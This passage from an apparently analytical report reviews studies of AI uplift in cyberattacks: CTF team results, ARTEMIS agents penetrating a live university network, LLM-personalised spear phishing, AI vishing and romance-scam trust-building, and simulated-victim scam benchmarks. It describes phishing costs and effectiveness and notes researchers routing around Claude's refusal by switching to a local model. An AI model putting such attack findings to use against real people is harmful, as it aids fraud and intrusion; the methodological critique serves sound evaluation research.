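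NeuroGrid, held over 72 hours in November 2025, was much larger. It had 36 challenges, and the AI agents worked under human supervision, so it compared people with agents to people without them. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security executives, counts only teams that attempted at least one challenge. Of the 958 human-only teams, 441 (46%) completed at least one. Of the 120 AI-assisted teams, 87 did, which is 72.5%, though Hack The Box reports 73.3%.

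AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. The ratio fell to 2.84 among the top 25% of teams, 2.3 among the top 10% and 1.69 among the top 5%.

For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the solve rate with AI by the solve rate without it, then averaged these ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. On the "very easy" challenges, the solve rates were 42.6% with AI and 19.1% without, a gap of 23.5 percentage points and a ratio of about 2.2. On the "easy" ones, they were 20.1% and 5.9%, so the gap was smaller, at 14.2 points, but the ratio was higher, at about 3.4. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the overall solve rates were 27% and 16%, a ratio of only 1.7.

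The ratio also falls towards 1.69 partly because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. The best human team solved all 36, against 32 for the best AI-assisted team. If strong human teams solve 60%, nobody can have more than 1.67 times their solve rate. A smaller ratio therefore doesn't prove that AI helps skilled people less. The elite figure may also rest on very few teams, since 5% of 120 teams is six.

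Press accounts disagree about whether AI helped the weaker teams. SecurityBrief US ran the headline "Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies", while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage in solve rate. The briefing supports Help Net Security. It attributes much of the 3.2-fold advantage to lower-ranked teams and says AI helped them solve more challenges, though it gives no separate ratio for them.

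The "hinders" claim is about speed. Hack The Box's press release said that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, but also that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve meaningfully more challenges. The slower pace may not mean that AI hindered these teams because, as in the uplift trials, a team that solves a challenge slowly with AI might not have solved it at all without it.

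The overall speed figures conflict as well. Help Net Security describes AI-assisted teams as marginally slower on average, whereas the briefing reports that they were 43% faster, based on median times. Both could be right if the first figure is a mean and a few AI-assisted teams were extremely slow. In the top 5%, AI-assisted teams were about 4.1 times as fast as unassisted teams.

None of these figures measures what AI did for the teams, because the teams chose for themselves whether to use it. The observed gap combines two things:

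observed gap = effect of AI on the teams that used it + gap that would have existed without AI.

At least one challenge was completed by 72.5% of the AI-assisted teams and 46% of the human-only teams, a gap of 26.5 points. Some of this gap seems likely to reflect differences between the teams rather than the effect of AI. People who set up an agent for a competition are probably quite committed, while more than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and many of those may have looked at one challenge and left. If, to take an invented figure, 60% of the AI-assisted teams would have completed a challenge without AI, the effect of AI would be 12.5 points, and the other 14 would reflect the kind of team that enters with an agent.

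Comparing teams of similar rank doesn't solve the selection problem, because AI affects rank. A mediocre team that reaches the top 5% with a good agent is then compared with teams that got there through their own skill. Hack The Box also uses rank as a proxy for career stage, labelling the figures for all teams "early career" although they include the elite teams. Random assignment, as in the RAND trial, would remove the selection problem.

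### Professionals and agents on a live network

Lin and colleagues recruited professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Each tester received $2,000 and an ordinary student account on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The network was in daily use, and nobody had planted flaws in it.

Lin and colleagues tested AI agents on the same network. In their own system, ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to other agents, up to eight at once in this test, and a separate module checks findings before submission. One configuration used GPT-5 throughout, and the other combined several models. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

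Each valid flaw earned points for technical complexity and for severity. Severity points ranged from 1 for a purely informational flaw to 8 for a critical one. Participants earned fewer points for a flaw if they confirmed it without exploiting it. For example, a critical flaw rated 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation was worth 14 points if exploited and 10.4 if only confirmed.

| Participant | Submissions | Valid | Total score |
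|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (Cybench's agent), GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better ARTEMIS configuration beat nine of the ten professionals. Its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would have come second on severity alone and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings. But the result is less certain than it looks, because Lin and colleagues report only one run of each configuration and acknowledge that the sample is too small for meaningful statistical tests. They also designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing an agent's approach with that of a strong participant,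 so that person's method may have contributed to the agent's score.

Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 configuration, which used GPT-5, beat only half of the professionals and had nearly half its submissions rejected. The configuration that came second cost $59 an hour.

The study also gives examples of why human difficulty can be a poor guide to difficulty for a model. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote-access page. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface, reported minor faults on the same page, and found the serious flaw only when Lin and colleagues gave it hints. The reverse happened with an old server whose outdated encryption made modern browsers refuse to open its page. The professionals gave up, while both ARTEMIS configurations got in from the command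 line. Human solving times would have made the first task look easy for the agent and the second nearly impossible.

CTF scores did not predict performance on this network either. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, with the same model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent scored 19.4. ARTEMIS helped the model plan and keep working over many hours, which short puzzles hardly require.

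The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The rules prohibited social engineering. Professionals normally have one or two weeks for such work, so their results under the ten-hour limit may understate what they can do.

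Such direct comparisons are rare. In their review of 18 prototypes published up to May 2025, Happe and Cito credit only one prototype, which Happe helped develop, with a human baseline. They don't count Cybench, although it grades its tasks by how long people took to solve them. A few other researchers used people's written solutions, which show a way to reach the answer but not how long it took to find.

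Happe and Cito also warn that human baselines are inherently not reproducible. Someone who has solved a task can't attempt it afresh, and another person may work at a different speed. Evaluators can still make a baseline more useful by publishing each participant's times and experience, and the number who gave up.

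## Social engineering tested on real people

In the attack on Calder Optics, *a* was the probability that an employee such as Ines lets the attacker in. A test on a network without users can't estimate *a*. To find out whether language models raise it, researchers have to send deceptive messages to real people, or at least ask people how they would respond. Most have studied spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each message to its recipient. Messages personalised by a model attract more clicks than generic ones. It is much less certain that a model writes them as well as a skilled person does, and researchers have rarely measured what happens after the click.

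### How a phishing experiment works

Researchers can test social engineering on an employer's staff or on volunteers. An employer can let them write to its whole staff, which gives a large sample of people doing their ordinary jobs. Volunteers are easier to question afterwards, but there are usually fewer of them, and they know they are in a study.

Obtaining consent complicates these studies because people who know that a message is a test will probably read it more carefully. Researchers can hide the purpose of the study and explain it afterwards in a debriefing, warn people that test messages are coming without saying when, or tell them everything and ask only for their opinions.

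The model then needs information about each recipient. If it has only an email address and a search engine, some of the details it uses will be wrong or about somebody else. Researchers can avoid most of these errors by asking participants to describe their own jobs, but then the model has information that an outsider might never find.

Click rates mean little without comparison messages. A generic message shows whether personal details help, and a human-written message shows whether the model does better than a human attacker. Researchers should assign the messages at random, as in an uplift trial. The messages should also differ only in the feature being tested, which is hard to arrange. For example, a personal note about someone's research and a generic password reminder differ in subject as well as in personal detail.

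If a spam filter blocks some of the messages, the number of clicks per message sent depends on both how persuasive the messages were and how well they got past the filter. To separate the two, researchers can ask the organisation's IT staff to let the messages through and then count only those that arrived, although an attacker wouldn't have that help.

### From opening a message to giving away a password

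Opening a message is the weakest outcome. Researchers can detect this by embedding an invisible image in the message and recording when it loads, but some mail programs block such images and others load them automatically. Reading email is also part of most people's work and rarely does harm by itself.

Clicks are easier to count, because researchers can give every recipient a different link. Someone who clicks has believed the message enough to act on it, but has usually lost nothing yet. Giving away credentials comes closest to harm, since an attacker with a working password may be able to sign in unless a second login check stops them. None of the three phishing studies below measured whether people gave away credentials. Two counted clicks, and one asked people what they would do.

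Reporting helps the defenders, and the same person can click and report, as Ines did when she mentioned the message to the IT desk. Suppose a campaign reaches all 300 of Calder's employees, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The probability that the SOC receives at least one report is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A message that people delete without reporting is therefore worse for the company than one that a few people report, even if both get the same number of clicks.

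### A field experiment at a German university

For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) wrote to all 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig as part of the university's regular security training. They say earlier trials of this size had tested only generic messages.

A web search for each email address found public information on 4,010 employees. Small open models running on the researchers' own hardware personalised messages for 3,310 of them. A senior researcher with the same sources personalised messages for another 100, spending seven minutes on each person. The remaining 600 received a generic message, as did everyone without public information. The generic messages were a password reminder adapted from earlier training and a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

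| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% in the first row because they divided by messages sent in that row and by messages delivered in the others. This makes little difference. Their main claim, that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74, has a larger problem, because most people in the generic groups had no public information about them, and people without public information clicked less than others. The 2.74 also appears to include the handwritten messages, since it matches the ratio for all personalised messages combined.

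The 600 controls allow a fairer comparison, because they and the colleagues who received personalised messages were chosen randomly. Of the 547 controls whose generic message arrived, 32 (5.9%) clicked. The models' messages were clicked about 1.8 times as often, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 to 2.5. That is a real advantage, but well short of "almost triples". Some of the advantage may also come from the subject matter, since the personalised messages were mostly about conferences and collaborations.

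Messages based on more information about a person did not work better. People with the shortest profiles clicked on 12.7% of the personalised messages, and people with the longest on 6.3%. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and left out specific details. Another possible explanation is that staff with a large public presence might be more careful. The generic messages help to test this, because everybody received the same text. Across both versions, 10 of 183 people clicked in the short-profile group and 10 of 183 in the long-profile group. General caution therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference, although ten clicks per group is weak evidence. Well-known academics may also be tired of conference invitations in particular.

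The human writer did far better than the models, with an interval of about 17% to 34%. This result comes from one researcher who spent seven minutes on each message, so a better writer or a better model might exceed it. It therefore doesn't establish an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, though Czybik and colleagues treat it as one.

The models were much cheaper than the researcher. Preparing messages for all 4,010 people cost about $120, or $0.03 each, mostly for 50 hours on a rented graphics processor. At a click rate of 10%, that is around $0.30 per click. The researcher's 24 clicks took 700 minutes of work, or nearly half an hour each. An attacker might spend that long on one particular person, but has little reason to if any victim will do.

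Czybik and colleagues consider their click rates a lower bound for LLM-written spear phishing, because the models were weak and the staff had received training and a warning a week earlier. The university exempted the sending server from its spam filter, which could have raised the rates. But when the researchers ran the messages through the filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949, so the exemption probably made little difference. The larger uncertainty is whether the rates apply outside this university. A hospital's staff might respond differently, and an attacker would write to them about other things.

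### A small trial in which people and models tied

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap between human and automated messages. The researchers recruited 101 volunteers on and around university campuses and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". Each volunteer gave an affiliation and a field of work. An agent running GPT-4o then searched the web for more information about them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the message.

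| Message | People | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Fully automated | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| Automated with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% |

The paper states the size of the expert group, and the other group sizes can be calculated from its exact percentages. In one place it gives 25 people for full automation and 26 for automation with human help. These numbers appear to be swapped, because no whole number of clicks among 25 people gives the 53.8% click rate for full automation. Both groups had 14 clicks, so the apparent two-point benefit of human help comes entirely from that group having one person fewer.

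For full automation, the 95% confidence interval is

0.54 ± 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 26) ≈ 0.54 ± 0.19,

or about 35% to 73%. The experts' interval is slightly wider. For the difference between the two groups, the interval runs from 28 points in the experts' favour to 27 points in the model's. The tie is therefore compatible with either side being far better. To rule out that the model is more than 10 points worse, with 80% power when the two are in fact equal, a trial would need

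*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.54 × 0.46 / 0.10² ≈ 307 people per group.

The experts' result is also an unreliable baseline. They wrote to a wide range of researchers about one cross-disciplinary project, while the model's messages drew on each person's own work. A formatting error also changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert messages. Of those 11 recipients, 8 clicked (72%), compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, but it is possible that the experts matched the model only because of the error.

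The conflict with the German experiment is less puzzling given how the two studies differed. The German experiment compared small models with a human writer who researched every recipient, while this one compared one of the best models of 2024 with experts who tailored their message lightly. Neither study compared a strong model with a person who researched every recipient.

The advantage over the control message is much clearer, at 42 points with an interval from about 19 to 65. However, the control was reused spam, which is easy to beat, and the volunteers were expecting emails based on what they had just told the researchers.

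Heiding and colleagues estimate that an automated message costs about five cents, while researching and writing one by hand takes 34 minutes. The five cents excludes the work of building their tool, which they estimate took 260 hours. To calculate profits, they also needed the share of clicks that earn the attacker money. They found no credible estimate, so they used conversion rates from ordinary online marketing, between 0.6% and 7.9%. Their claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on the assumption that these rates apply to phishing, and more clicks do not necessarily mean greater losses.

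They also tested models as filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked all 51 AI-generated messages from the trial as suspicious, although more than half of the people who received them had clicked. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. At that rate, a company would lose about one genuine email in seven and would soon switch the filter off.

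### Adding personal details one level at a time

In both experiments a message was either personalised or not. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) compared four levels of personalisation. They surveyed 180 working adults in the United States, who knew that every message was simulated phishing. Participants described their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote each of them eight messages, two at each level. The first level mentioned only the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project.

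Participants rated how convincing each message was and chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. Four messages failed to generate, which left 1,436 ratings.

| Level of detail | Mean rating (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1: workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2: name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3: responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4: colleague and project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

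The odds of choosing the link rose by 28% per level (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For someone with a 32% chance of choosing the link, one level raises the odds from 0.47 to 0.60, which raises the chance to about 38%, an increase of around 6 percentage points. The 28% figure comes from fitting a single trend to all four levels. When the levels were compared separately, only the fourth differed clearly from the first.

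Reporting fell as the messages became more personal. Among people who wouldn't open the link, the share who chose to report dropped from 37% to 28%. As a share of all ratings, reports dropped from about 25% to 16%. If people behaved the same way at work, defenders would get fewer warnings about the messages that more people fall for. However, participants could choose only one action in the survey, while a real employee might investigate first and report later.

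The participants' written explanations suggest why detail sometimes fails. About two thirds of their comments on personal details were favourable, and the rest mostly concerned details that were wrong or vague. One message mentioned lesson plans, which the participant said weren't part of the job. Comments about the channel were almost all negative, because people expected such a request in a chat program or by phone. A model may have accurate facts about someone's job but lack information about how colleagues there normally contact one another.

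These messages used better information than most attackers could get, since the participants supplied it themselves. An attacker relying on web searches would make more of the mistakes that aroused suspicion. But an attacker who had already broken into one employee's mailbox could read about colleagues and projects there.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to combine the three studies into one estimate of how often AI phishing works.

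| | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues | Francia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,741 university staff | 101 volunteers | 180 paid survey participants |
| What they expected | phishing tests at some point | marketing emails | simulated phishing |
| Source of personal details | web search | web search and sign-up form | the participants |
| Outcome | click | click | stated choice |
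| Least personal message | about 4% | 12% | 32% |
| Automated, most personal | 10% | 54% | 43% |

The average of the two click rates in the last row is 32%, which describes neither population. Pooling the clicks and recipients gives 10.7%, which almost entirely reflects the university experiment because it had more than 100 times as many recipients as the trial's automated group. Including the survey would mean counting stated intentions as clicks. Survey participants said they would open the link in 37% of ratings, although they knew the messages were fake. They were presumably imagining what they would do on an ordinary working day, and may have predicted it inaccurately.

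People's expectations probably pushed the rates in opposite directions. The university had told its staff to delete suspicious emails, while the volunteers were waiting for messages about their interests. The studies therefore differ in ecological validity, which is how closely behaviour in a study matches behaviour in the setting it represents. The university experiment comes closest to a real workplace.

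Dividing each rate by its own baseline removes some of these differences, but the ratios still range from 1.3 in the survey to 1.8 at the university and 4.7 in the small trial. The baselines were also unequal, because the university's password reminder imitated a service its staff used, whereas the volunteers got reworked spam. Rating how hard each message is to recognise on a common scale, such as the NIST Phish Scale, would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of a weak baseline.

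In all three studies, personalised messages did better than less personal ones, even though the studies took place in different countries and tested different models.

### Voice calls and week-long conversations

In voice phishing, or vishing, the caller can answer a suspicious target's questions. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested *ViKing*, a system that holds phone conversations without a human operator. Its bots called 240 people recruited online and obtained sensitive information from 52% of them. The share was 77% among participants who had not been warned about the risks of disclosure and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning.

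Disclosing information is closer to harm than clicking a link. The percentages show how much a warning can matter, which supports the view that the briefing at the German university lowered click rates there. They cover only the bots, so they can't show whether a human caller would have done better. The system dates from 2024, and a current one would probably sound more natural.

In romance-baiting, a fraud that takes weeks, scammers befriend a person online and later push them into fake investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and building trust, and senior staff then took over to extract money.

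To test the trust-building stage, Gressel and colleagues told 22 participants that they would exchange messages with two people for a week. One partner was a language model imitating how people text. Participants reported trusting the model more than the human partner (*p* = 0.007), and 46% did what the model asked, compared with 18% who did what the human asked.

If all 22 participants count, those percentages correspond to ten people who complied with the model and four who complied with the human. Because everyone had both partners, the difference would be statistically significant only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the model. Otherwise, chance remains a reasonable explanation. The result for trust is stronger, though it covers just one week. The experiment suggests that a model can do the work that occupies most of the staff, but the researchers could not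 ethically test the last stage, when the scammer asks for the victim's savings.

### What general persuasion experiments add

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, none involving security, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again.

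The models changed opinions more than every group of human persuaders did. They beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had prepared and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters against the model that had beaten them reduced the gap to 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

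The donations show that the effect isn't limited to answers on a scale. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams among the possible uses of such systems, and one would clearly be useful to a fraudster who already has somebody's attention. But the experiments didn't test whether a model can pass for a known supplier, get a suspicious person to reply at all, or persuade them to do something their employer has forbidden. Ines also has no good reason to give away her password, while people may have good reasons to change their minds about a policy.

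The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). An attacker posing as a colleague has to accept similar limits, because a long, instant and fact-filled reply would look strange. But the restricted model still equalled trained champions, which most scammers are not, and an attacker can run thousands of copies of a model at the same time.

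Tailoring may also matter less in persuasion than in phishing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages adapted to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive, with an earlier one by Hackenburg's group that found only small effects from personalisation. Phishing, however, uses personal details to make a message seem genuine, so a small effect on political opinions is weak evidence about whether naming a colleague helps a fraudster.

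### How the ethics of deception limit the measurements

The German researchers, Czybik and colleagues, did not ask staff for consent. The training was mandatory, and the university's elected staff council had approved it. Staff also could not withdraw their data, because the researchers recorded clicks anonymously so that nobody could punish an employee for clicking. The researchers justify this on the grounds that the study added little risk, since staff would have received test phishing anyway. They describe the choice between anonymity and a right to withdraw as a compromise and warn against using it as a template.

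That seems defensible for a link that leads to a training page, but it would be harder to defend if the page had collected passwords or the messages had used details of somebody's illness or family. The researchers read every message before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content. An attacker would not have done this, so the review protected the staff but also made the test slightly different from a real attack.

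Privacy rules had a bigger effect on what the experiment could measure. They were one reason the researchers used small models on local machines instead of stronger commercial ones. In an informal trial with people who had consented, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. The most realistic of the three studies therefore tested the weakest models. Because participants were anonymous, the researchers also couldn't track individuals, for example to find out whether those who clicked later reported the message.

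The volunteers in the American trial consented to receive emails but didn't know that the researchers would disguise the senders and track clicks. An ethics board approved this deception, and the researchers explained everything at the end. Every link led to a survey, so the trial could not measure how many people would have entered a password. Francia et al. avoided deception. Sending their fourth-level messages to real inboxes would have involved colleagues who had never agreed to take part, which is a major reason they measured intentions rather than actions.

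Researchers also can't choose participants the way criminals choose victims. The scammers Gressel and colleagues studied look for lonely people with money and drop everyone else. A study that singled out lonely people to deceive them would be very hard to justify, so experiments with ordinary volunteers may understate the effect on the people most at risk.

Studies on people are also slow. Francia and colleagues finished collecting data in May 2025, using a model released a year earlier, and published in September 2026. By then, attackers had access to much stronger models. Researchers can test a new model on simulated victims the day it is released, and no one is harmed if a simulated victim loses its savings.

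## Social engineering tested on simulated victims

The results of a test on simulated victims apply to a person like Ines only if the simulated victims react roughly as she would. None of the phishing and scam simulations described in detail below compared its victims' reactions with those of real targets.

### How a simulated attack works

In a scored dialogue, testers give the attacking model a role and a goal, such as posing as a recruiter to obtain financial details. They instruct a second model to play the victim, such as a trusting retiree, and often specify something that person should protect. The two models exchange messages until the attack succeeds, the victim recognises it, or they reach a limit, often ten turns each. A judge, which may be a third model, a set of rules or a human reader, then decides whether the attack worked.

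Simulated attacks can fail because some commercial models refuse to play the attacker. Lochstampfor and Roy (2026) wanted to simulate scams aimed at older people for *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection*. They first tried Claude, but its safeguards kept it from playing a scammer adequately, so they switched to a small Qwen model run on their own computer. In a test of how dangerous a model is, a refusal shows that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not how persuasive the model would be without them.

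A simulated victim can be too compliant, because companies train models to be helpful, or too suspicious, because the training data includes a great deal about scams. Its instructions can also determine the result in advance. Lochstampfor and Roy gave each victim a target outcome, which guided the conversation but did not guarantee how it ended. Of the 3,201 simulated victims, 534 (17%) complied fully. The target outcomes are not a problem for training scam-detection software, which was the researchers' purpose, but they mean that the 17% is not an estimate of how many older people would comply.

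A model acting as judge may reward fluent writing instead of success. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) lists known faults of such judges, including bias related to answer length and inconsistent use of the scoring guide. An attacker that writes long, polished messages might therefore score well even if the victim gives nothing away.

Simple rules avoid that bias but mislabel conversations. When Lochstampfor and Roy audited their rule-based labels, 49.8% needed changing. For example, the rules had labelled "I don't have my credit card right now" as compliance when the victim was refusing. The researchers corrected the labels with better rules and checked 28 conversations by hand. The labels matched human judgement in more than 90% of them. If that means 26 of 28, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 77%.

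Some designs have no separate judge. Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025), in *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, asked the simulated victim to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely it was to click on a link. Their program then kept and recombined the highest-rated attack strategies. Such a search may find real human weaknesses, but it may also find quirks of the model that plays the victim, and researchers can't tell which from the ratings.

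### The phishing test in CyberSecEval 3

Meta included an early automated test of this kind in CyberSecEval 3, alongside the trial with 62 employees. Wan and colleagues used a model to generate victims, each with an occupation, interests and a cultural background. Each tested model then tried to build rapport with a simulated victim and persuade it to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. A judge model scored 250 cases for each of the five tested models.

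Four people also rated the attackers on the same ten cases per model, from 1 (repetitive and unconvincing) to 5 (highly convincing). They didn't know which model had written what. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. These models are now far behind the best, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. If that figure covers all 50 rated conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.94. If it covers only the five models' averages, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.99, which is too wide to be of much use. A high correlation also doesn't show that the scores are at the right level, since a judge that scored every conversation one point above the human rating would have a correlation of exactly 1.

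The human raters checked the judge but did not check the simulated victim. They could confirm that an argument sounded convincing, but a model had decided how the victim replied. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like real people. Their main conclusion was that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose a greater phishing risk than other available models. This comparison depends on the simulation ranking the models correctly, which is a weaker requirement than predicting how many people each would deceive.

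### 18,648 simulated scams

In a much larger study, *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired eight newer models with one another and with themselves. Each model played both scammer and victim. The pairings produced 18,648 dialogues in English and Chinese, covering ten kinds of fraud that Chinese police had described. The victim was always an ordinary person with few other characteristics. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models because they consistently refused at the first turn.

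The scam succeeded in 4.1% of the Chinese dialogues and 5.4% of the English ones. The simulated victim explicitly recognised it in 37.9% of the Chinese dialogues and 32.6% of the English ones. Most of the others reached the ten-turn limit or broke down, usually because a model's safeguards intervened. Two trained annotators checked every outcome, so the labels are probably more reliable than those from a judge model alone. But a scam could count as successful if the victim only agreed to act. In one published example, the simulated victim, which had no money to lose, promised to make a small test deposit. This was a stated intention, like the choices in the American phishing survey.

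The English results for five of the models show how much the success rate depends on which model plays which part. The third column leaves out dialogues that broke down.

| Model | Success as attacker | Success as attacker, without breakdowns | Scammed as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.2% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Grok-4 | 8.5% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4% | 1.7% | 8.0% |
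| Qwen-Max | 0.4% | 0.8% | 16.5% |

Claude was the most successful attacker overall. But 37.6% of DeepSeek's attacks broke down, compared with 4.5% of Claude's, and DeepSeek was more successful than Claude in the attacks that continued. The first column shows what the models do with their safeguards. The second is a closer estimate of what they could do without them, but it is imperfect because the dialogues that broke down may have been the more blatant ones.

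The victims differed even more. Qwen-Max fell for about 20 times as many scams as DeepSeek, although both had the same instructions and faced the same attackers, so they cannot both represent an ordinary consumer. Yuan and colleagues say that their success rates do not estimate how well scams work on people. They wanted to study patterns in the conversations, such as which replies follow which tactics. The simulated scammers tried to create urgency in 78% of the English dialogues and 51% of the Chinese ones, and the victims often resisted by delaying or by checking the scammer's identity elsewhere.

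### Victims with personality traits

*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) introduces SE-VSim, which simulates victims with different personalities because a single generic victim can't show who is most at risk. Each victim's personality is described by one of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The attacker poses as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and tries to obtain personal information, financial details or intellectual property.

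The dataset contains 900 malicious conversations and 450 harmless ones. Outcomes have three levels: the attacker fails, gains trust that it could exploit later, or fully achieves its goal. The middle level is useful because real fraudsters often spend weeks building trust before asking for anything.

Two people labelled the malicious conversations, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them as a third annotator. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.796. Kappa is

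(*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement that chance would produce. A value near 0.8 is high, but it pools the agreement between the two people with the agreement between each person and the model. The people may have agreed with each other more often than with GPT-4o-mini. As in CyberSecEval 3, the check also concerns only the labels.

Highly agreeable victims were more likely to fall for the attacks, and so were highly conscientious ones, especially when the attacker posed as a funding agency. Kumarage and colleagues compare this with earlier psychological research and conclude that the simulation captures known human weaknesses. The comparison is weak support, because either result for conscientiousness would have matched some of the research they cite. Some of that work links *low* conscientiousness to careless behaviour online, and other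 work suggests that conscientious people follow false instructions because they respect rules.

The attack's success against agreeable simulated victims may show that the model followed its instructions, not that agreeable people are easier to deceive. Trust is part of what "agreeable" means, so a model told to be agreeable will probably be trusting.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, describes a limited check in which researchers gave models standard personality questionnaires and tested whether the answers had the same statistical structure as human answers. Passing would show that a simulated personality is coherent, but not that it reacts to a scam as a person with that personality would.

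### What would validate a simulated victim

A direct test would give the same messages to people and to simulated victims, then check whether the simulation ranks the messages in the same order, produces similar absolute rates, and shows similar differences between groups of people.

Suppose Calder Optics tests four messages on a sample of its staff and on simulated employees, with these invented results:

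| Message | Staff who click | Simulated employees who click |
|---|---|---|
| Password reminder | 2% | 40% |
| Survey invitation | 4% | 55% |
| Conference invitation | 8% | 70% |
| Note about a shared project | 16% | 80% |

The order of the messages by click rate is the same for staff and simulated employees, so the rank correlation is 1. But if an attacker sent the last message to all 300 employees, the simulation would predict 240 clicks, and the real number would be about 48. The simulation also understates the value of personal detail, because staff click on the last message eight times as often as on the first, while simulated employees click on it only twice as often.

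Calder could not correct this with a single factor. Dividing the simulated rates by 20 gives the right rate for the password reminder, but it reduces the last message's 80% to 4%, when the right rate is 16%. A more flexible correction could fit all four rows, but Calder would need more human data to test it on a fifth message.

A simulation can also get the average click rate right but the rates for particular groups wrong. Suppose half of Calder's employees are sales staff, who click on the last message 24% of the time, and half are engineers, who click 8% of the time. A simulation that gave 16% for both groups would match the average, but it would give Calder no reason to train the sales staff first.

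A correct ranking is enough for a company that only wants to know which of two models writes better phishing messages, but estimating *a*, the probability that an employee lets the attacker in, also requires correct rates.

### Simulated people compared with real ones

Researchers have made such comparisons more thoroughly outside security. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, in which a user asks an AI agent for help. The simulated users behaved more alike and were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. As judges, the models often gave more favourable ratings than people did.

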